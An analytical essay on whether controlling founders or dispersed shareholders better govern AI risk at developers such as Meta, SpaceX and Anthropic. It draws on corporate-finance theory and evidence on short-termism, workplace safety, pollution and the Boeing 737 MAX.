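# Whether a controlling founder is a better steward of AI risk than dispersed investors

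## Founder control, dispersed ownership and what good stewardship of AI risk would mean

Under founder control, the person or group who started a company can decide shareholder votes alone, usually while owning much less than half of it. Several companies that build the most capable AI work this way. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Elon Musk controls the rocket company SpaceX and, through it, the AI developer xAI. Seven co-founders voting together hold a majority of the votes at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The alternative is dispersed ownership, where many funds and individuals hold the shares and none has voting control, as at Microsoft.

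Who controls an AI company matters for AI risk because safety can reduce profit. A developer may have to delay a release, turn away a customer or use scarce computing power for testing. A chief executive whom investors can replace will find it hard to keep making choices that lower expected profit. Defenders of founder control argue that a founder whom nobody can dismiss is freer to make them. Critics answer that nobody can then stop a founder who sees no danger, or who sees it and proceeds anyway.

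### Shares, votes and boards

A share gives its owner a claim on part of a company's profits and, usually, a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires a chief executive to run the company, sets the chief executive's pay and can dismiss them. Shareholders vote directly on a few large decisions, such as mergers.

A chief executive can be very powerful without controlling the company. Of his two largest companies, Elon Musk controls SpaceX but not Tesla. Tesla has had a single class of share since it listed in 2010, and Musk has about a fifth of the votes. Investors have campaigned for his dismissal, and a shareholder with nine shares won a court order cancelling his 2018 pay package, which an appeal court restored in late 2025, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Musk told investors in July 2025 that he wanted enough control over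 Tesla to steer it well but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX he has about 85% of the votes and company terms restrict shareholder lawsuits, and Mint judged it nearly impossible to fire him.

A controller is someone who can decide shareholder votes alone. His directors keep their legal duties, and most of them may be independent of the company, as eleven of Meta's twelve nominees were in 2026, but he decides who sits on the board. John Elkann, one of Meta's independent directors, won re-election in May 2026 with 82.7% of the votes. Mr. CorpGov's newsletter article *Meta AGM Results* (2026) subtracts Zuckerberg's votes and puts Elkann's support among everyone else at 44.6%. Anthropic is unusual because its founders have the majority of general votes while a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

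### The voting arithmetic

The usual tool of founder control is dual-class shares: two or more kinds of share with different votes, typically ten for insiders and one for the public. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction *x* of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and that everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder casts 10*x* votes and the others cast 1 − *x*, so his share of the votes is

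10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 13% of the equity has 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87), or about 60%, of the votes. He can outvote all other shareholders combined if his share of the equity, *x*, is more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%, because 10*x* is then greater than 1 − *x*.

The formula fits Meta closely. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, lists 341.8 million ten-vote shares under Zuckerberg's name on 1 April, about 13.5% of the roughly 2.54 billion shares of both kinds. The formula gives him 60.9% of the votes. The company reports 60.8%, slightly less because other people hold a few of the ten-vote shares. Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his stake and keep his majority if the shares he sold became one-vote shares, as they normally do at dual-class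 companies.

Zuckerberg's share of the vote is even larger at an actual meeting, because some other shareholders don't take part. Meta (2026) reported that holders of about 1.76 billion one-vote shares, four fifths of all such shares, took part in the May meeting in person or by proxy. He held 66% of the votes represented there.

The wedge is the gap between a shareholder's share of the votes and his share of the ownership. At Meta it is about 47 percentage points. Economists care about it because of agency costs, which are the losses owners suffer when the person deciding for them has his own interests and bears only part of the result, plus what they spend on monitoring him. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the idea its standard form in 1976. If Zuckerberg wastes a billion dollars of Meta's money, he bears about $135 million of the loss and the other shareholders bear $865 million.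 The same division applies if he forgoes a billion dollars by delaying a dangerous model. A wedge therefore reduces the controller's own loss from either waste or caution, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which he will choose.

### Who controls which developer

The table gives the latest figures, with those for Musk's companies taken from Hindustan Times' *Tesla-SpaceX merger*, citing Reuters. The entry for Anthropic's vote comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which described it on the day the company listed. The figure for its founders' ownership is the sum of the seven stakes of about 3.2% each in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A dash means that none of these sources gives the figure.

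| Developer | Who can decide shareholder votes | Votes | Ownership | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | about 13.5% | 1 April 2026 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | about 85% | roughly 38–46% (estimate) | October 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through high-vote shares | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, by majority among themselves | 50.1% | about 22% of ordinary (Class A) shares | November 2026 |
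| Tesla | Nobody; Musk is the leading holder | about 20% | about 20% | October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Nobody | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | No founder; a nonprofit foundation appoints the board | – | – | October 2025 structure |

For SpaceX, the simple formula would put Musk's ownership at 36%, but it assumes that the founder holds every ten-vote share. Musk holds about 94% of them, so his 85% of the votes implies that he owns about 46% of all shares. The lower end of the range is based on the voting share of just over 82% reported in AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), published the day before the company was due to list. Both estimates probably overstate his economic stake, since SpaceX lets him vote some stock awards that he has not yet earned.

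Tesla may soon move from dispersed ownership to founder control. Pritchard (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies could agree an all-stock merger by the end of the year, subject to approval by holders of half of all Tesla's shares. Barclays analysts estimated that Musk would own about 37% of the merged company and hold about 56% of its votes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. OpenAI fits neither category well, since neither a founder nor dispersed investors control it. It is useful as a comparison mainly because its chief executive does not hold a majority himself.

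### The case for the founder and the case against

The argument for founder control starts from a warning by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means in 1932 that when many small shareholders own a company, none of them watches it, and the managers run it for themselves. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, argue that a controlling shareholder solves this problem because most of his wealth and his reputation depend on the company, he can hold managers to account, and he can keep to a plan that the market dislikes. They cite Alphabet, whose founders ignored years of pressure from analysts to make cuts to projects such as DeepMind and the self-driving car unit Waymo.

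The argument that founder control protects research spending can also be applied to safety spending at AI companies. The benefits of caution are distant and hard for outsiders to verify, so investors who can replace a chief executive will be tempted to treat it as waste. A founder with a secure voting majority can refuse them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed this independence for his company on the day it listed, writing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's prospectus had also told prospective buyers that the company's decisions might conflict with their financial interests, including long-term ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

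Critics point out, however, that secure votes protect a founder whether he is cautious or reckless, and continue to protect him if his judgement declines. The Council of Institutional Investors, which has long opposed dual-class shares, says in a statement quoted in Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) that deference to founders can entrench management and blind it to the need for a change of strategy. Other shareholders may see a founder's error and still be unable to act on it. In 2026 an investment firm's pension plan proposed that Meta move to one vote per share. Meta's board opposed the change, arguing that the present structure lets management focus on the long term, and the proposal received 26.5% of the votes. Mr. CorpGov estimates that it won 85.2% of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's.

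Share-price records do not settle the dispute. Reuters cited one study in which dual-class companies in a broad American index outperformed the others over five and ten years, and another in which their early valuation premium became a discount about seven to nine years after listing. Sonnenfeld and Tian themselves describe the results as a barbell, with great successes at one end and disasters at the other. An investor who owns shares at both ends can offset the losses with the gains. The public cannot offset catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or harm of similar scale, because one reckless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, however well the others behave.

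The founder argument is also harder to apply to AI because catastrophic AI risk is mostly an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the company. Berle and Means, like Jensen and Meckling, worried about managers who fail their shareholders, but a manager who served shareholders perfectly would still have reason to impose such harm whenever the shareholders gained by it. A controlling founder therefore has to do more than look after his company well. He has to be willing to spend his own money, and other shareholders' money, to benefit strangers, which an investor who wanted only profit would see as an agency cost. The usual defence of founders seems to us weakest here, because evidence that they build valuable companies does not show that they will give up value to protect anyone else.

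### A test for stewardship

Good stewardship of AI risk means using power over a developer with proper care for the people it could harm. Four questions test for it, and they apply equally to a founder and to a hired chief executive:

- Does the decision-maker notice the risk? Warnings have to reach him and he has to take them seriously. Voting control has no direct bearing on this, although staff may hesitate to bring bad news to someone whom nobody can remove.
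- Does he accept a cost to reduce it? Speeches are weak evidence. A postponed product or a refused contract is better evidence, provided that ordinary commercial motives do not explain it equally well.
- Does he bind himself to that choice? A promise that he can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient is worth less than a charter term, contract or law that somebody else can enforce. A controller has a particular problem here, because his votes may allow him to rewrite the company's own rules.
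- Does somebody correct him when he is wrong? A board, court, regulator or group of investors must be able to find the error and change the decision while there is still time.

Amodei's pledge shows that these questions can have different answers. It is good evidence that he has noticed the risk. Until a delay actually hurts the company, it is weak evidence that he would accept losses for the sake of safety, and by itself it gives nobody outside the company a means of enforcement. Binding a founder to a safety policy can also conflict with correcting his mistakes, because any errors in the policy become harder to fix.

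The founder's results on this test mean little without a fair comparison, which is a hired chief executive under the investors who actually exist. An ideal board, expert in AI and concerned for the public, would beat most founders, but removing a founder's extra votes would give the decision to funds that may not want it rather than create such a board. Brian Jacobsen, a strategist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that most investors no longer regard voting rights as valuable. By Mr. CorpGov's figures for Meta's 2026 meeting, without Zuckerberg's votes a proposal for a report on the company's use of data in AI would have received 32.9% and a proposal on data protection and AI chatbots 21.3%, so the other shareholders would have rejected both.

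Defenders of founder control also make this kind of comparison, and they sometimes overstate their case. Sonnenfeld and Tian list famous collapses, including Enron, Lehman Brothers, FTX and Theranos, and say that almost all of the companies were single-class or private. Enron and Lehman are fair examples of dispersed ownership failing. But FTX and Theranos were private companies whose founders held voting control, so they count as evidence against founder control.

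### Product harm and catastrophe

Most of what researchers know about corporate safety relates to ordinary product harm, such as injuries, defective goods, breaches of privacy or distress among young users. This harm recurs, so companies and regulators can count it. The victims can sue, and the company eventually bears part of the cost. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. The agreement came late, but the company and its investors could learn from it.

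A catastrophe may have no precedent to learn from, and it may leave nobody able to collect damages. Even if courts still function, a company cannot pay more than it has, and its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. The financial pressure that makes a manufacturer recall a faulty product may therefore be weak or absent when the danger is much larger.

Evidence about product harm is still somewhat useful, because how a leader treats unwelcome findings from his own staff probably indicates something about how he would treat a warning about a dangerous model. Such evidence is a poorer guide to how much he would give up to prevent a disaster. A founder who shrugs off harm to his users might still fear one that could kill him and his family too. And a company may have an excellent recall record only because recalls cost less than lawsuits.

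## Whether stock-market pressure makes companies cut long-term investment

Defenders of founder control assume that the stock market pushes managers into short-termism, which means giving up long-run value to improve near-term earnings or the share price. If they are wrong, a founder's extra votes protect against a pressure that hardly exists. Economists have mostly tested for short-termism in ordinary investment, such as equipment and research, because companies publish figures for it.

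### How the pressure works

Cutting research raises this year's profit and lowers profit later. Investors who understand this should mark the shares down, so a manager who cares about the share price should have no reason to cut research. Michael Jensen argued along these lines in the 1980s. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the pressure to cut can persist even when investors make no systematic mistakes.

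In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which changes with the strength of the business, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody can see the two parts separately, so investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones and set the share price accordingly. The manager can raise this year's earnings in ways that reduce next year's, such as skimping on customer service or charging high prices that eventually drive buyers away. Investors can't see how much he does this, because their figures don't separate investment in things like customer service from ordinary running costs.

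Call the amount he borrows *b* and the earnings he loses next year *c*(*b*). The first dollar costs 1 + *r* next year, where *r* is the return that investors require. Each further dollar costs more, because he gives up his least valuable projects first. The company is worth most when he borrows nothing. But he also cares about today's share price, perhaps because a bidder may buy the company or because it will have to issue new stock. Stein represents these reasons by π, the fraction of his own shares that the manager expects to sell at the current price. If an extra dollar of earnings leads investors to expect α dollars more in every later year, it raises the company's value by α/*r*. The manager borrows until

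*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/*r*]

where *c*′(*b*) is next year's cost of the last dollar he borrows.

If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + *r* and he borrows nothing. Suppose instead that investors require 10%, that he expects to sell a tenth of his shares, and that α is 0.2. The right-hand side is then about 1.47, so he will give up about $1.47 next year to report one more dollar now. He turns down any investment that shareholders can't easily see if it returns less than 47%, although they require only 10%.

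Investors know that managers do this, and they allow for it when they value the company. A manager who stopped borrowing would report lower earnings than investors expected, and they would take the shortfall as a sign that the business was weakening. So every manager borrows even though it fools nobody, and the companies are worth less than they could be. Stein compares the result to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

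The model also predicts that managers will cut spending that outsiders cannot identify and will be least likely to cut plant and equipment, which is clearly visible in company accounts. Start-ups should feel less pressure than mature companies, because a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future and α is small. In the example above, an α of zero would lower the manager's hurdle from 47% to 22%.

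### What executives say and what companies do

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of finance executives at 401 companies. They were asked what their own company might do if it was about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Of the respondents, 79.9% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% that it might delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. At technology companies the figures were 90.0% and 71.8%. One executive said that missing the target would mean losing their job.

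That fear supports the case for founders, since nobody can dismiss a controlling founder for a bad quarter. But in the same survey, 80.2% of executives at companies where insiders owned a large part of the stock said they would cut discretionary spending, against 78.5% where insiders owned little, a difference that was not statistically significant. Large insider stakes did not make companies noticeably more patient, though owning stock is not the same as controlling the votes.

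Only about one in ten of the executives Graham and colleagues approached replied, and those who did may act differently in a real quarter than they said they would in a hypothetical one. They admitted only to small or moderate sacrifices, which many thought justified because they expected investors to overreact to a missed target.

To measure actual behaviour, researchers need to know how a listed company would have invested without stock-market pressure. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared private American companies with listed ones of similar size in the same industry between 2002 and 2011. The private companies increased their fixed assets each year by an average of 6.8% of total assets, and the listed ones by 3.7%. Private companies also responded more strongly to new opportunities, raising investment by about 1.2% of assets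 when sales growth rose by ten percentage points, compared with about 0.3% for listed companies.

Private and listed companies differ in many ways besides short-term pressure, so Asker and colleagues looked for a pattern that only short-termism would produce. They found that the gap in responsiveness disappeared in industries where share prices do not react to earnings news and widened where prices react strongly. They also found that companies that listed without raising new money invested more in the five years before listing than afterwards.

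The private companies are a fairly good stand-in for founder control in that most of the larger ones (83%, according to a Federal Reserve survey that the paper cites) are managed by their controlling shareholder. But unlike Zuckerberg, that shareholder usually owns much of the company he controls. The result is also a poor guide to giant companies, because most of the matched listed companies came from the smallest tenth of the stock market, and the largest tenth responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did. The data on private companies also left out research spending, which matters a great deal at an AI developer.

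Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, measured the manager's interest in the share price, which Stein called π. Companies often pay a chief executive in shares and options that he cannot sell or use until they vest, usually several years later. He cares more about the share price in the quarter when they vest. The board set the vesting date years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's current opportunities.

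Across 26,724 quarters of chief executives' tenure, companies increased research and capital spending more slowly when more of the chief executive's stock was vesting. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting stock was associated with a fall in annual investment of 0.2% of assets, which is about a ninth of the average investment rate, or $1.8 million a year at the median company. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in quarters when more stock vested, and chief executives tended to sell shares just after such guidance.

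This is probably the best evidence that a manager's concern for the share price changes what his company does, although the effect is modest. It does not prove that the cuts were harmful, since a chief executive might cut wasteful spending when his shares were about to vest. Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in costs or sales growth, which counts against that explanation, but they could observe only how much companies invested, not how well. A follow-up, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), acknowledges that it is difficult to show that such actions erode long-run value.

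Newer work suggests that stock-market pressure affects some companies more than others. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers who know whether a blow to their company's value will last. Those who face a temporary setback cut investment to raise earnings and show investors that the company is sound. Companies with strong fundamentals do not need to prove this and can keep investing. The paper tests the theory on the 2003 mutual fund trading scandal, which put pressure on share prices for reasons plausibly unrelated to the companies themselves. If the model is right, a very profitable developer such as Meta needs less protection from the market than a weaker one, with or without a controlling founder.

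### The sceptics

If short-termism did serious damage, it should be visible in the economy as a whole. The Harvard law professor Mark Roe looked for such damage and found little. In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact*, a chapter of his book *Missing the Target*, Roe (2022) points out that corporate research spending has been rising faster than the economy. Capital spending has declined, but according to *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture*, Roe observes that it declined more sharply in other rich countries, where companies depend less on the stock market, than in the United States.

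Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, noted that critics had been accusing U.S. companies of short-termism for at least 35 years, long enough for the decline they predicted to have appeared. He examined corporate profits, company valuations, venture capital and private equity, and found little long-term evidence of that decline.

These figures rule out the most alarming versions of the theory, but they do not show how much companies would have invested without stock-market pressure. Roe accepts that the remaining question is whether research is rising fast enough. Economists can also learn little from national totals about the hard-to-see spending that Stein expected managers to cut first.

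Roe's other evidence is the enormous value that investors place on technology companies. In a book extract in Business Law Today, he lists Microsoft at $1.2 trillion and Amazon at $971 billion in 2020, and argues that a market that values such companies so highly is not one to worry about. These valuations do show that investors will pay for distant profits. But his examples also include Alphabet and Facebook (now Meta), whose founders controlled the votes. Their success is equally consistent with Roe's view that investors are patient and with the view that founders with secure control did not need patient investors.

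The company studies and the national figures can both be right. Stock-market pressure seems to shift spending at many listed companies, most of them smaller than the leading AI developers, without severely reducing investment across the economy. Shielding a founder from that pressure has some value, but less than defenders of founder control often claim.

### Which way the pressure points in AI

Both sides of this debate usually treat more investment as better. At an AI developer, much of the investment pays for data centres and chips, which let the company build more powerful models sooner. Investors who reward this spending add to the race between developers. Those who resist it slow development, whatever their motives, unless a founder can ignore them.

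Share prices have both fallen and risen after large technology companies announced higher capital spending. Meta and Alphabet both raised their capital spending forecasts on 29 October 2025. The next day Meta's shares fell by about 11%, while Alphabet's rose by 2% to 3%. In January 2026 Meta forecast capital spending of $115–135 billion for the year, up from about $72 billion in 2025, and its shares rose by about 10%. Microsoft's shares fell by about 10% the same day, after it reported record capital spending.

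Each of these announcements came with other news. Meta's October results, for example, included a tax charge of nearly $16 billion, and its January results came with a strong sales forecast. Still, investors probably cared about how soon AI spending would bring in revenue, and do not seem to have objected to the spending itself. Alphabet had customers who rent its computers, while Meta had no comparable business.

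Even a share-price change caused only by news of an investment would be hard to interpret. Stein showed that shares can rise on such news while managers invest too little overall, because those managers approve only very good projects. A fall could mean that investors are impatient, or that they have judged correctly that the company is overspending.

The October fall in Meta's share price did not deter Zuckerberg. He announced a much larger budget three months later, and no shareholder could have forced him to reconsider. A hired chief executive might not have reconsidered either. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, also saw its shares fall about 3% that day, yet its capital spending rose from about $35 billion that quarter to more than $37 billion the next. Companies order data centres well in advance, so a single quarter is weak evidence, but the comparison gives no sign that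 dispersed investors would have slowed Meta's spending much.

Safety work is more exposed to this pressure than data centres are. Investors can see a data centre, and its cost reduces earnings only gradually, as the company writes down its value over several years. As Edmans and colleagues explain, companies generally deduct research spending from earnings at once. Safety testing is a small part of a research budget, and outsiders would struggle to notice if it shrank. A manager under pressure could therefore save money on testing while still building at full speed. The same pressure could make a developer both faster and less careful, though this is an inference from the theory, because none of these studies measured safety spending.

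Postponing a release is also an investment in this sense, because the company gives up revenue now for a smaller chance of trouble later. Investors see the missing revenue at once but cannot easily tell whether the developer is being careful or its model is not good enough. A founder with secure voting control can tolerate being misunderstood for longer than a chief executive who might lose his job over it, so here the theory does favour the founder.

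Stock-market pressure is a reason to prefer a controlling founder only to the extent that the company itself would pay for any harm. The cost *c*(*b*) in Stein's formula leaves out harm to outsiders, so even a manager with no interest in today's share price could release an AI system too soon. Roe (2022) similarly argues in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* that longer stock-market horizons would do little or nothing to reduce climate change.

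A founder with a voting majority still faces pressure from investors if he needs their money. Stein counts the need to issue new stock as a separate source of pressure, and he compares cash reserves to a takeover defence. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents revealed $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. Shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's seven founders, but the company may have to raise more capital from investors to meet those commitments. Meta can pay for much of its construction from advertising profits, so Zuckerberg is more independent of investors.

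Anthropic's losses don't necessarily protect it from stock-market pressure. Current earnings are a poor guide to a young company's future, so investors in a company without profits look for other signs of strength, such as revenue growth or the performance of its newest model. Its managers then have the same reason to inflate those signs as other managers have to inflate earnings, and they can do so by releasing a model early.

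## Whether market pressure makes companies less safe

Investment figures are only a rough guide to safety, because a company can invest heavily and still injure its workers or poison its neighbours. Economists have also measured harm directly, using injury records and pollution reports. Several have studied whether harm varies with who owns a company or with the pressure on its managers to meet earnings forecasts.

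### Injuries at work

Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) examines companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, since they are the most likely to have strained to reach the target. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 American companies between 2002 and 2011 (MEC&F Expert Engineers, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, 2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at the others (OHS Insider, *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*), a difference of roughly 12%. Companies with more injuries also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

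Business weakness alone would not explain why companies that narrowly met their forecasts had more accidents, because the comparison group included companies that missed theirs. But a company might narrowly meet its forecast because its staff worked long hours to fill a rush of orders, and tired people have more accidents regardless of the share price. The comparison is also only between companies under more and less market pressure, so it does not show whether founders run safer companies than hired executives.

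Buyouts come closer to testing how ownership affects safety. When a private equity firm buys a listed company, it leaves the stock market and the company answers to one owner. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) matched injury records to 244 listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. It followed workplaces from four years before the purchase to four years after, and compared each with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per hundred employees, or 11.1% to 15.0%, relative to the comparison group. Changes in reporting probably don't explain the fall, because inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations.

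Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts followed and whose large shareholders traded often, which fits the idea that pressure from the stock market had contributed to injuries. One former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that his firm sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years after buying a company, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Cohn and colleagues still call any conclusion about short-termism speculative.

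Private equity owners are also a poor stand-in for controlling founders. They watch managers closely and can dismiss them, so the chief executive of a bought-out company has little protection from their pressure. The safety improvements may have paid for themselves, so they are not evidence that an owner would accept costly caution. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell.

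*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) tracked 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed between private and listed owners. When a mine came under listed ownership, it produced 13.2% more coal per hour worked. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, but the most dangerous kinds did not increase. Deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average.

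These changes occurred only in years when coal prices were falling. Managers are more likely to lose their jobs in those years, and dispersed shareholders struggle to tell bad luck from bad management. The changes also appeared only at mines near the owner's headquarters, which suggests that private owners had been protecting people they lived among. The evidence is limited because only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and deaths are rare enough that a few accidents could alter the result considerably. The 2021 version had not been peer reviewed, and Gilje and Wittry's 2022 revision no longer describes the decline in safety as dramatic.

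Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, finding fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. The unadjusted rates in the paper's appendix are 7.9 per hundred employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to closer scrutiny of listed companies by journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries increased more at listed companies than at private ones.

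The findings may conflict because Liang and colleagues compared different companies, while the mine and buyout studies followed the same workplaces through a change of owner. If scrutiny makes listed companies safer, Meta still benefits, because it is listed and reporters follow it closely. But bad publicity threatens Zuckerberg less than it would threaten a chief executive whom shareholders could remove.

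### Pollution and family control

A company bears part of the cost when its workers get hurt, through compensation claims, lost working time and higher staff turnover. It bears much less of the harm from its greenhouse gases, so emissions are a better test than injuries of whether an owner will give up profit to protect strangers.

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared listed and private companies using emissions reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2007 and 2016. Private companies without private equity owners emitted about 33% less than similar listed companies, and 72% less in a separate dataset of large emitters. Companies with private equity owners emitted no less than listed ones, so leaving the stock market was apparently not enough to make a company cleaner.

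Few of the companies were private, and many of the private energy companies were cooperatives, which belong to their customers. The result also depends on adjusting for industry, size and other differences. Without those adjustments, listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue on average.

Among the listed companies, Shive and Forster also found no link between emissions and two common defences against hostile takeovers: staggered boards, whose directors face election in different years, and poison pills, which let a board dilute an unwelcome bidder's stake. Companies that promised executives a large payment if they lost their jobs after a takeover emitted more, as did companies whose share prices reacted strongly to earnings news. Companies with more mutual fund ownership emitted less. Earnings pressure may therefore increase pollution, but protecting managers from removal does not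 seem to reduce it.

Family-controlled listed companies are a closer match for founder-controlled AI developers. Berrone, Cruz and colleagues (2010), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, compared 194 listed American companies between 1998 and 2002 and found better environmental performance at the family-controlled ones, particularly at the local level. They argue that families value more than money in a company, including the family's reputation. Gomez-Mejia, Muñoz-Bullón and colleagues, in *Ethical correlates of family control*, found a similar advantage across 22 European countries.

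Doshi, Dowell and Toffel also found that facilities close to headquarters reduced their toxic emissions more than distant ones, which fits the evidence from the coal mines. Owners seem to take more care over people they might meet, which is less reassuring at an AI company whose products can harm people anywhere.

A larger and more recent study contradicts the favourable view of family control. In *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* (2024, revised May 2026), Dyck, Lins and colleagues examined the self-reported emissions of 3,769 companies in 35 countries outside the United States for 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to gather public evidence of each controlling family's concern for the environment, such as donations, campaigning and personal investments. Companies whose controlling families showed little concern emitted about 25% more carbon than widely held companies,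 while those whose families showed strong concern emitted about the same as widely held ones.

In countries and industries where cutting emissions was probably cheap, companies controlled by concerned families emitted 10% to 24% less than widely held companies. Where it was probably expensive, family-controlled companies emitted about 20% to 50% more than widely held ones, regardless of how concerned the family appeared.

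Donations and campaigning may reflect a wish for good publicity as much as real concern. Dyck and colleagues could also estimate the cost of emissions cuts only by country and industry. They suspect that an earlier study favouring family companies went wrong by relying on estimated emissions, because companies with bad figures may have chosen not to publish them. This criticism does not apply to Berrone and colleagues, who studied companies that had to report their figures. The newer evidence is still a serious problem for the founder argument, because delaying a leading AI model can be very expensive, and the families' apparent concern made no visible difference where acting on it was expensive.

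### Companies with extra votes for insiders

Other dual-class companies are the closest comparison for Meta and SpaceX. *Is Insider Control Good for Environmental Performance?* (2018) found that dual-class companies performed worse on environmental measures than single-class ones. The difference came from companies with a large wedge, the gap between insiders' share of votes and their share of equity. Small increases in insiders' voting control were associated with better performance, but large increases were associated with worse performance. Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, likewise found that a larger wedge was associated with poorer social responsibility, mainly towards employees and local communities.

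*Firm Ownership and Pollution* gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. It argues that small shareholders want a company to spend more on avoiding pollution, because they lose less profit for the same environmental benefit. A founder with a large wedge between voting power and ownership should therefore lose relatively little by being cautious, since other shareholders would bear most of the cost, as they would at Meta. The dual-class results suggest that controllers do not generally use their votes to favor caution.

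These results don't prove that extra votes cause harm, because founders who insist on keeping control may differ from other founders in how they treat employees and neighbours. Measures of social responsibility are also less reliable than counts of injuries or deaths, because a company's published policies can raise its score.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Critics of shareholder pressure often point to Boeing, which has no controlling shareholder. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had spent more than $40 billion buying back its shares since 2013, and critics argue that it should have spent more on engineering instead.

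In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor reading indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 final report. These included the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, but also a repair shop's error in calibrating the sensor and mistakes by the airline's maintenance staff and crew. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report, but American and French investigators objected that the report gave too little weight to the crew's actions.

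The majority staff of a US House of Representatives committee concluded in September 2020 that competition with Airbus had put the MAX programme under heavy financial pressure, that production pressure had jeopardised safety, and that Boeing had withheld important information from the regulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so Boeing had a financial reason to play down how much the aircraft had changed.

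The inquiries support the claim that cost and schedule pressure contributed to the crashes, but they did not establish that dispersed ownership caused that pressure. A controlling founder would also have faced competition from Airbus. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. The settlement also stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not assisted it.

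Dispersed ownership made it easier to hold Boeing's leaders to account after the two crashes. The board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, whereas a founder with a voting majority could have refused to leave. Shareholders also sued the directors over their oversight of aircraft safety, and the case was settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. But both the dismissal and the lawsuit came too late to prevent the second crash.

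### From frequent harm to a rare catastrophe

Boeing's accounts gave investors little sign of the danger. In January 2019, three months after the first MAX crash, the company reported record annual revenue of $101 billion. A month earlier, the American regulator had estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

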